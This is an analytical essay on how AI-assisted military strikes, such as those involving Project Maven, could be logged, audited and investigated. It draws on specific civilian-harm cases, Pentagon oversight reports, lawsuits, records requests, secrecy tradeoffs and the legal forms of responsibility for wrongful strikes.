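To rerun a model, an auditor needs the same version of the model and the data it used at the time. If an official corrects the building's database entry the morning after the strike, an auditor who opens the database a month later will read "repair shop" and may wrongly conclude that staff ignored an accurate record. Storing a copy of the original entry in the log, or keeping every earlier version in the database, prevents this mistake. Models also change, as Maven's did in 2026, and an auditor can repeat an old query only if someone has kept the old model runnable.

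Even then, a language model may answer the same prompt differently, because such models usually pick each next word partly at random from the likely candidates. Engineers can switch this off or store the starting value of the random numbers, but small rounding differences between computers can still change which word is picked when two are almost equally likely. Suppose a model would propose the building in 70% of runs. An auditor who repeats the prompt once has a 30% chance of not seeing the building, and she might then suspect that someone had altered the log. If she repeats it 100 times, she can estimate the share to within about nine percentage points and see that the building's place on the list was partly due to chance.

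An auditor can therefore use a good log to establish what the system displayed, to whom, and on the basis of which records, but not why a complex model produced one answer rather than another. To check whether the records were true, the auditor needs evidence from outside the system, such as the relative's report in the table.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and reaffirmed them in 2021. One of them, "traceable", requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". This covers how the department develops and deploys a system. An auditor could cite it to request a system's design documents, but it does not mention a log of individual decisions or how long anyone must keep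 one.

The law of armed conflict requires states to suppress violations and prosecute serious ones, but according to Just Security it does not explicitly require investigations to collect any particular evidence. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends that states use "all feasible means" to collect and preserve evidence.

In 2021 the Pentagon issued six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked officials on ten AI projects how closely their projects followed the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the results, which GAO published on 14 October. Most projects had at least begun to follow the tenets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system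 continuously after deployment. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show reliably how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But an official who does not know whether monitoring will take place is unlikely to have specified what it should record.

The most detailed study of the written rules is by Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* They examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main procedure for buying software. They invented a targeting system that combines images, radar and intercepts and recommends targets to a human operator, then worked through the documents that its managers would have to write in the planning phase. For comparison they did the same with a conventional program that plans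 fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

Only testing got the top rating for the targeting system, and that rating depended on managers finding and applying supplementary guidance. Data governance, traceability, maintenance and human oversight were rated partial. The pathway requires no document dedicated to human oversight, so a manager can complete planning without showing that an operator can override the system. The pathway also does not clearly require a record that connects each released version to its training data, model and settings. Lugo and Davis warn that without this record, a team may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software exploit, poisoned data, a compromised model or a component bought from someone else. Ordinary version control was generally enough for the flight planner, because its logic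 is transparent and the same inputs produce the same route.

The missing oversight document would be a plan for the whole program rather than a log of each strike, though the plan is the natural place to specify what the log must contain. The study is limited as evidence of practice because the system was fictional and one of the two researchers, who has worked in defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings. A real program office may record far more than the rules require. But the findings show that no office has to, so the quality of an audit trail depends on who runs the program. Directive 3000.09 doesn't change this for advisory software, since its special approvals apply to autonomous weapons.

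### The independent testing office

A log entry that names the model version is more useful if an auditor can look up how that version performed in tests. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such tests for major weapon systems and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), its staff fell from 126 to 30 and it lost oversight of 90 programs.

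GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Staff told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that the risk of delivering weapons with undocumented shortfalls had grown. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the office needs its own repository for such data, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Another open question is whether the law should extend the office's mandate to cover a fast-track route for new weapons.

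These cuts affect weapons testing in general. They make it less likely that an independent expert has examined a particular AI model, or that an auditor will find a report on it, but they don't prove that any AI system went untested.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said soon afterwards that machine learning had helped to narrow down the targets for these strikes, according to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*.

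Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, identifies one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student. His brother said al-Rawi was standing a few metres from a parked car when a strike on it killed him. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence, dated 29 January 2025, that does not describe the circumstances of the strike.

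When the journalists asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson said that a comprehensive investigation had taken place and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had no way of knowing whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that, according to the command, investigators found no errors in the vetting or the collateral damage estimate.

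Both statements could be true if the strike file has no field for AI, because an investigator would then find no indication of AI whether or not a model was involved. In that case, the first statement would not show how the staff chose the target. The information may also exist in a system that the spokesperson's office could not search, or the command may have preferred not to release it. Airwars reports that the military cannot tell in general which strikes relied on machine learning, but the statement it quotes is only about this strike.

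Moore's account makes it likely that AI had some part in the strike, because the number of strikes she described is about the number of targets attacked that night, but it does not show that a model proposed the car. Al-Rawi's death does not prove that the car was wrongly classified, since he was a bystander and the car may have been a lawful target. An auditor would need the missing record to tell a mistake about the target from a failure to notice a young man beside it.

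The gap may be common. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. Many of them date from the campaign against Islamic State, when there was less AI to examine, so the omission matters more in recent cases.

Marking AI's involvement is technically easy. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, said the agency had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If software copied that label into the target folder and then into the strike report, Central Command could answer the journalists' question by searching those reports. According to Military Times, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA has proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties include AI's involvement, which would be possible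 only if someone had recorded it.

### Auditing strikes that nobody complained about

Militaries mostly investigate a strike after someone reports harm. This misses cases where the witnesses are dead, have fled or cannot contact the attacker. It also misses wrong classifications that killed nobody, such as a strike on an empty repair shop. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Congress in September that the Pentagon should review after each operation whether AI-assisted systems had identified their targets correctly. He also asked to what extent it was checking this for thousands of strikes.

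Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and receives complaints about 40. Auditors examine all 40 and find 20 wrong classifications. They also draw 96 of the other 960 at random and find three more. At that rate, there would be about 30 errors among the strikes without a complaint and about 50 in total, and an audit based on complaints alone would have found only 20 of them. With a sample this small, the number of unreported errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 85. A larger sample would narrow the range.

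Random selection measures how often a force is wrong, but it finds few of the individual mistakes because it leaves out nine in ten of the strikes that drew no complaint. In Lawfare, Ben Waldman and Michel Paradis proposed a different method, an independent audit of every strike that bypasses the normal targeting process, which would be stricter the more steps the unit had skipped. They were responding to reports that US forces in Syria had avoided review by declaring strikes to be self-defence. One Air Force officer told the New York Times that such strikes made up about 80% of sorties by late 2018. Waldman and Paradis argue that people follow rules more carefully when they are certain that someone will check. They also cite an Israeli Supreme Court ruling that made a thorough, independent investigation a condition of targeted killings.

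A similar trigger would suit decision-support systems. Such a system could automatically select for audit every strike where the log shows that no reviewer opened the underlying evidence, or that the target scored just above a recently lowered threshold. A force could also audit a random sample of the other strikes to check whether the triggers were missing a common kind of error.

The labour required is a serious objection to audits if each one is a full investigation. CENTCOM gave a general a team of ten to investigate a 2023 strike. They interviewed more than 40 witnesses and travelled to Iraq and Jordan, and the inquiry ran from 6 June to 15 November. If the ten worked on it full-time, that is about 4.4 years of labour, and 100 such inquiries a year would occupy about 440 people. With a complete audit trail, one auditor might review a strike at a desk in two days. At that rate, 100 reviews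 would take one person about a working year. Doubtful cases would still go to a full team.

A desk review is no better than the pre-strike reviews at exposing an outdated record, so auditors need new evidence for at least some of the sample, such as later imagery, local business records or interviews. Records of strike outcomes are also often poor. According to Waldman and Paradis, a study by the research organisation RAND found that the US team tracking civilian harm received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones. In Gaza, according to the intelligence officers, staff stopped checking the results of strikes on junior targets.

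The need for speed is a weaker objection to keeping an audit trail than to lengthening the review before a strike. Software can store screens, scores and times without delaying anyone, and the audit comes afterwards. Writing down reasons does take time. At 30 seconds per target, it would take staff a little over eight hours for 1,000 targets, which is modest for a planned campaign. Even 30 seconds could matter to a crew under fire, but they could record their reasons by voice or after landing. Hegseth has argued that in military AI the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". His argument applies less to a log that runs in the background than to slow approval of new systems.

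People may also write their records to satisfy the auditor. An analyst who expects trouble over a recorded doubt may only mention it in conversation, which would leave the dissent field empty in the cases where it mattered. A force can reduce this risk by protecting people who record doubts and asking more questions about files that contain none.

### Logs that reveal tampering

After a strike goes wrong, the people who control the log may have a motive to change it. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable, though it does not prevent them. Software computes a fingerprint of each entry, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before it. If an officer later changes "20 seconds" to "20 minutes" in entry 500, the recomputed fingerprints for that entry and every later one will no longer match the recorded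 ones.

The officer could recompute all the later fingerprints, so the force must regularly give the latest one to a body outside the chain of command, such as a court or a congressional committee. A suitably designed fingerprint does not reveal the entries behind it, which makes the method unusually compatible with classification. Computing the fingerprints also takes few resources compared with storing the images and video.

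The method protects only what someone has entered. If an analyst falsely records that she checked an independent source, the log will preserve the false entry. If staff agree on a target by telephone and never open the software, the log will have no entry for that decision. Auditors would have to compare the log with other records, such as the number of bombs released, to find strikes missing from it.

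### Auditors who can see the secrets

The strongest objection to publishing an audit trail is that its entries could reveal what a drone can detect, whose phone an agency has tapped or how to evade detection by a model. Auditors with security clearances could examine the full trail and publish only their conclusions, for example that 11 of 200 sampled targets were civilian and that 30 remained unresolved.

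On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's testing office moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that only authorised personnel can enter. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of US weaknesses. That concern is reasonable for reports that describe the faults of particular weapons, but much weaker for an overall error rate, which may help an enemy a little but does not reveal which sensor, terrain or disguise caused the errors.

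Under the proposal, cleared auditors could also be stopped from publishing if they depended on the Pentagon for their budget and their permission to publish. The Pentagon's weapons testing office had published its reports for years, and the law requires it to put them online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An internal decision still ended public access. The auditors would therefore need an outside employer and a legal right to release a minimum set of figures.

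The public would still have to trust conclusions that it cannot check. It would have more reason to trust them if the auditors drew the sample themselves from a complete list of strikes, instead of receiving files that the command had chosen. The auditors could also publish how many records they asked for and did not get. This would expose gaps in the audit trail, such as a command being unable to produce the model version or the reviewer's actions for half of the sample, without disclosing any targets.

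## What can outsiders find out about a strike?

Several groups outside the targeting staff oversee or investigate strikes, but each can examine only part of the evidence. Inspectors general and some members of Congress can read classified records but are allowed to publish little of what they read. Journalists and casualty monitors, who can publish what they find, work mostly from wreckage, pictures and witnesses. That evidence can show who died and what weapon killed them, but rarely whether a model helped to choose the target.

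### The Pentagon's inspector general

An inspector general investigates a government department from within. The Pentagon's inspector general has staff with security clearances and a legal right to the department's records, so they could read a target folder or question the analyst who wrote it. The defence secretary may stop an inquiry to protect certain secrets, but must then tell Congress.

In May 2026 the inspector general released a review of the Pentagon's 2022 plan for civilian harm mitigation. According to Military Times, the reviewers found that the department had lost or reassigned staff, stopped funding a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and let a senior steering committee stop meeting. They assessed the plan as a whole and did not determine whether a model contributed to any particular strike. The loss of the data platform makes that harder to find out, because an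 official checking whether several mistaken strikes had relied on the same software would need the cases in one place.

Inspectors general also work for an administration that can remove them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) lists the firing of inspectors general among the changes that more than a dozen current and former national security staff described to the newsroom ProPublica.

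### What Congress can demand

Since 2018, Section 1057 of the defence act passed in 2017 has required the Pentagon to send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties. The report must cover investigations and efforts to reduce harm, but the law does not require officials to record whether AI contributed to an incident.

The annual reports have often given lower figures than outside counts. In June 2018 the Pentagon told Congress that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017, according to Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019). It conceded two deaths there for 2018. According to Airwars, Amnesty International examined five strikes between October 2017 and December 2018 and found compelling evidence that they had killed 14 civilians.

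Still, the reporting duty can lead to an admission. In one annual report, the Pentagon publicly confirmed for the first time that a strike in eastern Syria on 18 March 2019 had harmed civilians. According to Airwars, the US-led coalition had twice rejected the case as "non-credible" and reopened it only after widespread media attention.

Members of Congress have also written letters about Minab. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used AI, including the Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target. On 8 October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers pressed Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran. A week later Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay of the Minab report "disgraceful". A Pentagon official told reporters that the investigation was continuing, although others told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, according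 to The Straits Times.

The recipient of a letter does not have to answer it. A committee can issue a subpoena, but the majority party normally controls that power, and the letters came from the Democratic minority. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). They have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports.

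Congress may also compel disclosure by law. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final Minab report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon would keep some control over the timing, because the 30 days would not begin while it maintained that the investigation was unfinished. The committee could also receive the report without the public reading it. The Senate's broader draft seeks the release of the Minab report and other investigations into civilian harm.

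The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The two chambers were still negotiating in mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle the bill and the Pentagon's funding at the same time (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). Neither a final text of the bill nor the Minab report appears to have become public by early December.

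Serving personnel can also take information directly to Congress. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a complaint that Major Stephen Ramsbottom sent to the armed services committees on 13 November. Ramsbottom, who survived an Iranian drone strike on a US command post in Kuwait, alleged that senior officials had ignored warnings about the post's defences. An analyst who knew what Maven had displayed about the Minab school could approach the same committees.

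### The journalists who sued over a kill list

Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist named on the leaked SKYNET slide, sued the US government in Washington in 2017. His fellow plaintiff was Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who reported from rebel-held Syria. They claimed that officials had put them on a kill list, and they wanted their names removed until they could contest the decision.

A federal court hears a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a plausible claim that the defendant has injured him or is about to. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims for lack of standing, finding that only speculation connected his SKYNET score to a decision to kill him. She allowed part of Kareem's case to continue because he had described five strikes that narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016.

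The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In 2019 Collyer accepted that the privilege covered information about whether the United States had targeted Kareem. The case could not go on without that information, so she dismissed it.

In *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021), the appeals court set aside the 2019 judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case for a different reason, which was that Kareem had lacked standing from the start. Several forces were bombing the area, and the judges found that he had not plausibly shown that the attacks were American or that he was their target. They did not rule on the state secrets claim, and no judge decided whether either man was on a list.

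The standing rule is hard for such a plaintiff to meet, because the best evidence that he is a target is in the files he is suing to obtain. Zaidan had unusually good evidence, a leaked document with his name on it, and it was not enough. But if a looser rule made the government answer everyone who could describe a near miss, a real militant could sue to learn whether the United States was hunting him. The government could not solve this by denying only the false claims, because the other plaintiffs could then infer from its silence that they were targets.

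### What records requests brought out

Lawsuits seeking documents have achieved more. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a US agency for records and sue if it refuses, without having to show any injury. The agency may still withhold properly classified material.

The New York Times began requesting the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in March 2017 and later sued. The newspaper obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, according to its December 2021 investigation by Azmat Khan, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Fewer than 20 had been public before.

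The assessments include some of the messages that drone crews and controllers typed during a strike, so a reader can follow part of a decision minute by minute. In one log from Mosul in January 2017, the controllers cleared an attack on a building, and someone wrote "looks like children as well" only towards the end. Officials had blacked out the type of weapon and the number of men, women and children the crew had counted beforehand, so a reader can't establish what the crew had reported at the start.

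The files also show how little the military's assessors knew of events on the ground. They had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases in the whole set. They regularly dismissed reports because the video showed no bodies in the rubble, although the footage was often too short to be conclusive. Khan and her colleagues visited the sites of 60 strikes that the military had accepted had harmed civilians, and of about three dozen others. In 35 of the accepted cases, they found the exact point of impact and people who had been there. The witnesses' accounts often matched the basic facts in the files but differed sharply from the military's assessment of what had happened.

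A similar request might not reveal a model's part in a strike, because a requester can obtain only what somebody wrote down. The US assessments that Airwars reviewed never examined the technology behind the choice of target, and most of the Times's files concern strikes from before the Pentagon deployed Maven.

### What suppliers can observe

A supplier's knowledge of how an armed force uses its product depends largely on who runs the software. Anthropic, for example, could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. Palantir's people at Central Command's headquarters can learn more about how staff use Maven, but they have a duty not to discuss the classified work they have access to.

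Cloud companies can measure how much storage and computing a customer buys, but often can't tell what the customer uses them for. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and that it could not observe how customers used its software on their own servers. That August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then searched its business records, without opening the customer's data, and found support for parts of the report. In September it disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

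Microsoft could act because the storage was on its own servers and journalists had told it what to look for. A supplier whose model runs on a classified government network has neither advantage. It would usually learn that someone had broken its terms only from the customer, a leak or the press.

### What investigators can establish from the ground

Satellite images from before and after an attack can date the destruction of a building to within days or hours. Investigators match the buildings and hills in a video with a map to find where it was filmed, and estimate the time from the shadows. Part numbers and the shape of an engine or fin can identify the weapon, and some weapons narrow the list of possible attackers considerably. Only a few states own Tomahawk missiles, for instance. Witnesses, death certificates, identity papers and hospital records establish who died.

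Investigators can sometimes infer what the attacker meant to hit. Khan reports that American precision bombs nearly always hit the point they are aimed at, so a direct hit on a house suggests that someone chose the house. It is much harder to find out why, because a missile leaves the same crater whether the target came from a model, an informant or an old map.

The Associated Press reconstructed the Minab strike from video footage, human rights reports and interviews with people inside and outside Iran, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Four months after the attack, it still could not determine how many munitions hit the school or compile a complete list of the dead. The reporters attribute these gaps to the Pentagon's silence and the Iranian government's political use of the attack.

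A mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council can request a government's records and publish legal findings, but it cannot compel an armed force to hand anything over. When one such mission found reasonable grounds to call the Minab strike a war crime, the Pentagon's own report was still secret.

It is sometimes unclear who carried out a strike. Axadle's *Civilians reportedly killed in covert UAE and US airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), which relays an investigation by the Guardian, describes a strike on 10 November that killed two men in the mountains of northern Somalia. A relative said they were gathering frankincense. Suspicion first fell on the United States, but US Africa Command, which directs American operations on most of the continent, said it had carried out no strike that day. Local security officials said the United Arab Emirates was the only other foreign force bombing those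 mountains. Its government did not answer questions about the attack.

Outsiders may not be able to tell who caused a death even when a military acknowledges a strike. Africa Command confirmed that it had struck the Jamaame area of southern Somalia on 14 and 15 November 2025. Residents described deaths and injuries, and a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths there between 16 and 18 November. But that figure covers ground fighting as well as air strikes, so it does not establish which force killed whom. Africa Command concluded that the evidence did not meet its standard, which requires that US forces be more likely than not to have been responsible. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* (2026), the command did not specify whether anyone had interviewed the victims or hospital staff.

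Outsiders depend almost entirely on insiders to learn what part a model played in a strike. The public learned of Lavender from intelligence officers, of SKYNET from leaked slides, and of Maven's role in the February 2024 strikes from a Central Command officer. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told Congress in September that information about military AI has often come from investigative reporters and whistleblowers rather than governments.

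### The vehicle in Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends when helicopters fired on their vehicle. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm.

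*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, connects this attack with Project Maven, based on Manson's book. Most surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

Barakat told his story to the US broadcaster NPR within weeks of the raid, so the victims, the place and the attacker were public in 2019. The software's role remained unknown for more than six years and became public only because somebody told a book's author. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. The military opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

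If Manson's account is right, the detector worked as designed, because there was a vehicle on the road. The lethal mistake would be the next judgement, that the people inside were a threat. Nobody has published what the commander knew about them, how long he had to decide or what the software displayed besides the vehicle's position. The case is therefore good evidence that a model's output contributed to an attack on people who, by the survivor's account, were civilians, but much weaker evidence that the model classified anyone wrongly.

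The case also shows how a model that only finds objects can affect who dies. Without the detection, the crew might never have considered the vehicle. But a vehicle approaching a raid could have carried armed men, in which case the detection might have saved the soldiers' lives.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

The second part of the same investigation looks for a pattern across many strikes. According to Manson, the Pentagon brought Maven to Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars has records of alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the figures, and the deaths per 100 strikes can be calculated from them.

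| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If each strike had been as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. On that calculation, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more frequent strikes and about 19 from a higher toll per strike.

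The change per strike could also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The two shares differ by about six percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The death toll per strike is even less certain, because one very deadly attack can change it considerably.

The larger difficulty is that other things changed at almost the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) gives a similar account of these changes. The military also began using private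 contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths without Maven.

The rules changed about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers roughly sixteen months under the old rules and eight under the new. It would be better to compare only those eight months with the later period, although that comparison would rest on few strikes. Africa Command's own counts suggest that the campaign had already intensified before Maven arrived. It reported 35 strikes in 2017, nearly all before Maven could have had any effect, and 47 in 2018 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019), then 63 in 2019 (From the Trenches World Report, *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*).

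The command declared 110 strikes in 2018 and 2019, while Airwars recorded 153 over nearly the same two years. Some of the additional strikes may have been secret American ones, and some may have been the work of other forces. According to an analysis carried by Hiiraan Online, broad criteria help Airwars catch covert US strikes that officials might pass off as someone else's, but can also lead it to attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Casualty counts differ much more. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths over the whole campaign at 91 to 167, of which US forces had confirmed five.

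It is also unclear how much the military used Maven in Somalia, where a crew may have relied on the boxes Maven drew on its screen or ignored them. Manson reports that the first models sometimes detected under 10% of objects in unfamiliar terrain. But the developers had trained them on thousands of hours of Somali footage, so the models may have done better there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

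The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven increased civilian harm. The result is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, as Shabibi argues, but also with looser rules causing the harm and the software making no difference. Maven may even have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. Shabibi's statement that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate is better supported. When the reporters questioned Palantir, a spokesperson called its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures in the published reply.

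If Africa Command marked which strikes used Maven, researchers could run a much better test by comparing strikes with and without it in the same months, under the same rules.

### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to keep parts of a strike secret. Details of a strike, like a published audit trail, could reveal a drone's capabilities, a tapped phone or a way to evade a model. An enemy who learns which phone led to a target may also kill the person who supplied the number. Africa Command withholds details of units and equipment from its press releases "to ensure continued operations security".

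Commanders also worry about propaganda. Africa Command has said that the armed group al-Shabaab benefits from allegations of civilian casualties, spreads old or doctored footage and coerces residents into making false claims. This is a good reason to check outside reports carefully, but a weaker reason to withhold the military's own evidence, which could disprove a false claim.

Secrecy can also conceal mistakes. The day after a strike near the Somali town of El Buur in April 2018, Africa Command said it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2019). Outsiders could not read the Pentagon's investigation until 2023, when The Intercept published it (Pulitzer Center, 2023).

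One way to test a claim that information must stay secret is to ask what releasing it would let an enemy do that it cannot do already. The table applies this test to facts a military might release some months after a strike.

| Information | What an enemy could gain | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Date, place and force responsible | Little, because people at the site know when and where it happened; naming a secret partner could end its cooperation | Release |
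| Whether a model nominated or ranked the target | Little, because officials have already described such uses in public | Release |
| Number of dead, and how many the military counts as civilians | Material for propaganda, but nothing about sensors or sources | Release |
| Date of the last check on the target | Little for one destroyed building; for a whole target list, a guide to sites nobody is watching | Release for single strikes only |
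| Limit on expected civilian deaths | The number of civilians to keep near a target | Withhold while in force |
| Score threshold and the features a model uses | Behaviour to change or imitate | Withhold |
| Intercepts, informants and full-quality video | An identity, a tapped phone or the reach of a camera | Withhold |

However, if a military marked every strike that relied on a model, an enemy with hundreds of entries might work out where the model performs poorly. Publishing yearly totals for each region, and details only for strikes that harmed civilians, would reduce this risk.

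The standard of proof for a strike is a harder case. Africa Command told The Intercept (2019) that a retired general had described its targeting standards inaccurately, but refused to correct him for "operational security reasons". An enemy who knew the exact rules on civilians could exploit them. But the older requirement of near certainty was public, so the government had previously judged that it could disclose at least the general standard.

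Most of the facts about the Minab strike that matter to outsiders are in the upper half of the table. They include how old the record was, who last checked it and whether Maven ranked the school. Unnamed officials have already told reporters much of this, so an enemy would gain little from official confirmation. The Pentagon could black out the imagery and database details, then release the rest.

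The Army did something similar with its inquiry into the Iranian drone strike that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait on the second day of the war. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes the nearly 400-page report that the Army gave to the soldiers' families. The report disclosed that radar had failed to detect the drone, which would clearly interest Iran, but more than 50 of its pages were entirely blank. The Army had not formally published the report, and an inquiry into its own losses reveals less about how it selects targets than an inquiry into a strike would. But the officers who prepared it had to separate dangerous details from harmless ones, and a public version of the Minab report would require the same work.

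## Who is answerable when the judgement is wrong?

Even when the facts of a strike are published, who must answer for it depends on the form of responsibility, because each form has its own test. Suppose a force destroys the two-storey building and then learns that it was a repair shop. The state may owe the mechanics' families compensation even if no soldier committed a crime. A court martial may convict an analyst for skipping a check, although an international court would acquit the commander who relied on her work. A model's advice makes some of these tests harder to meet than others.

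### What each form of responsibility requires

| Form | What someone must prove | How a model's advice affects the proof |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state's forces carried out the attack, and it broke international law | Very little, because a state answers for its forces whatever tools they use |
| Individual criminal liability | A particular person did the prohibited act with the required state of mind | A high score supports an honest belief; a known error rate may show awareness of the risk |
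| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known and failed to act | If the subordinates honestly trusted the model, there may be no crime |
| Military discipline | A service member neglected a duty that they knew or should have known about | Depends on whether orders or training told users what to check |
| Supplier liability | A defect or broken promise caused the harm, and no immunity applies | The customer's data and the human approval are rival causes |
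| Moral blame | A person knew enough, and had enough control, to have acted better | Knowledge and control may lie with different people |

State responsibility is the easiest to establish. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and customary law has a similar rule. The state is therefore liable whether the error began with an analyst, a database or a model.

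Enforcement is much harder. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Victims rarely succeed in American courts either. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan. The owners sued, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2010, holding that judges could not review the president's choice of a military target.

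Criminal liability requires an individual defendant and a court with jurisdiction. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no jurisdiction over Minab because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it, as the legal scholar Heidi Matthews explains in *AI is shortening the “kill chain” in Iran war*, an interview in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but prosecutors could then also examine the conduct of Iranian officials. The court has claimed jurisdiction in Gaza since 2021, which Israel disputes.

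A commander can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates. Joseph Orenstein, a retired US Army lawyer who analysed the Minab strike for Just Security, thinks such liability is unlikely in that case. He says the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. But the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, applies the conscious disregard test to civilian superiors and holds a military commander liable if he "should have known", which is easier to prove. Orenstein's conclusion may still be right, because the subordinates must first have committed a crime, and an honest mistake about a building usually isn't one.

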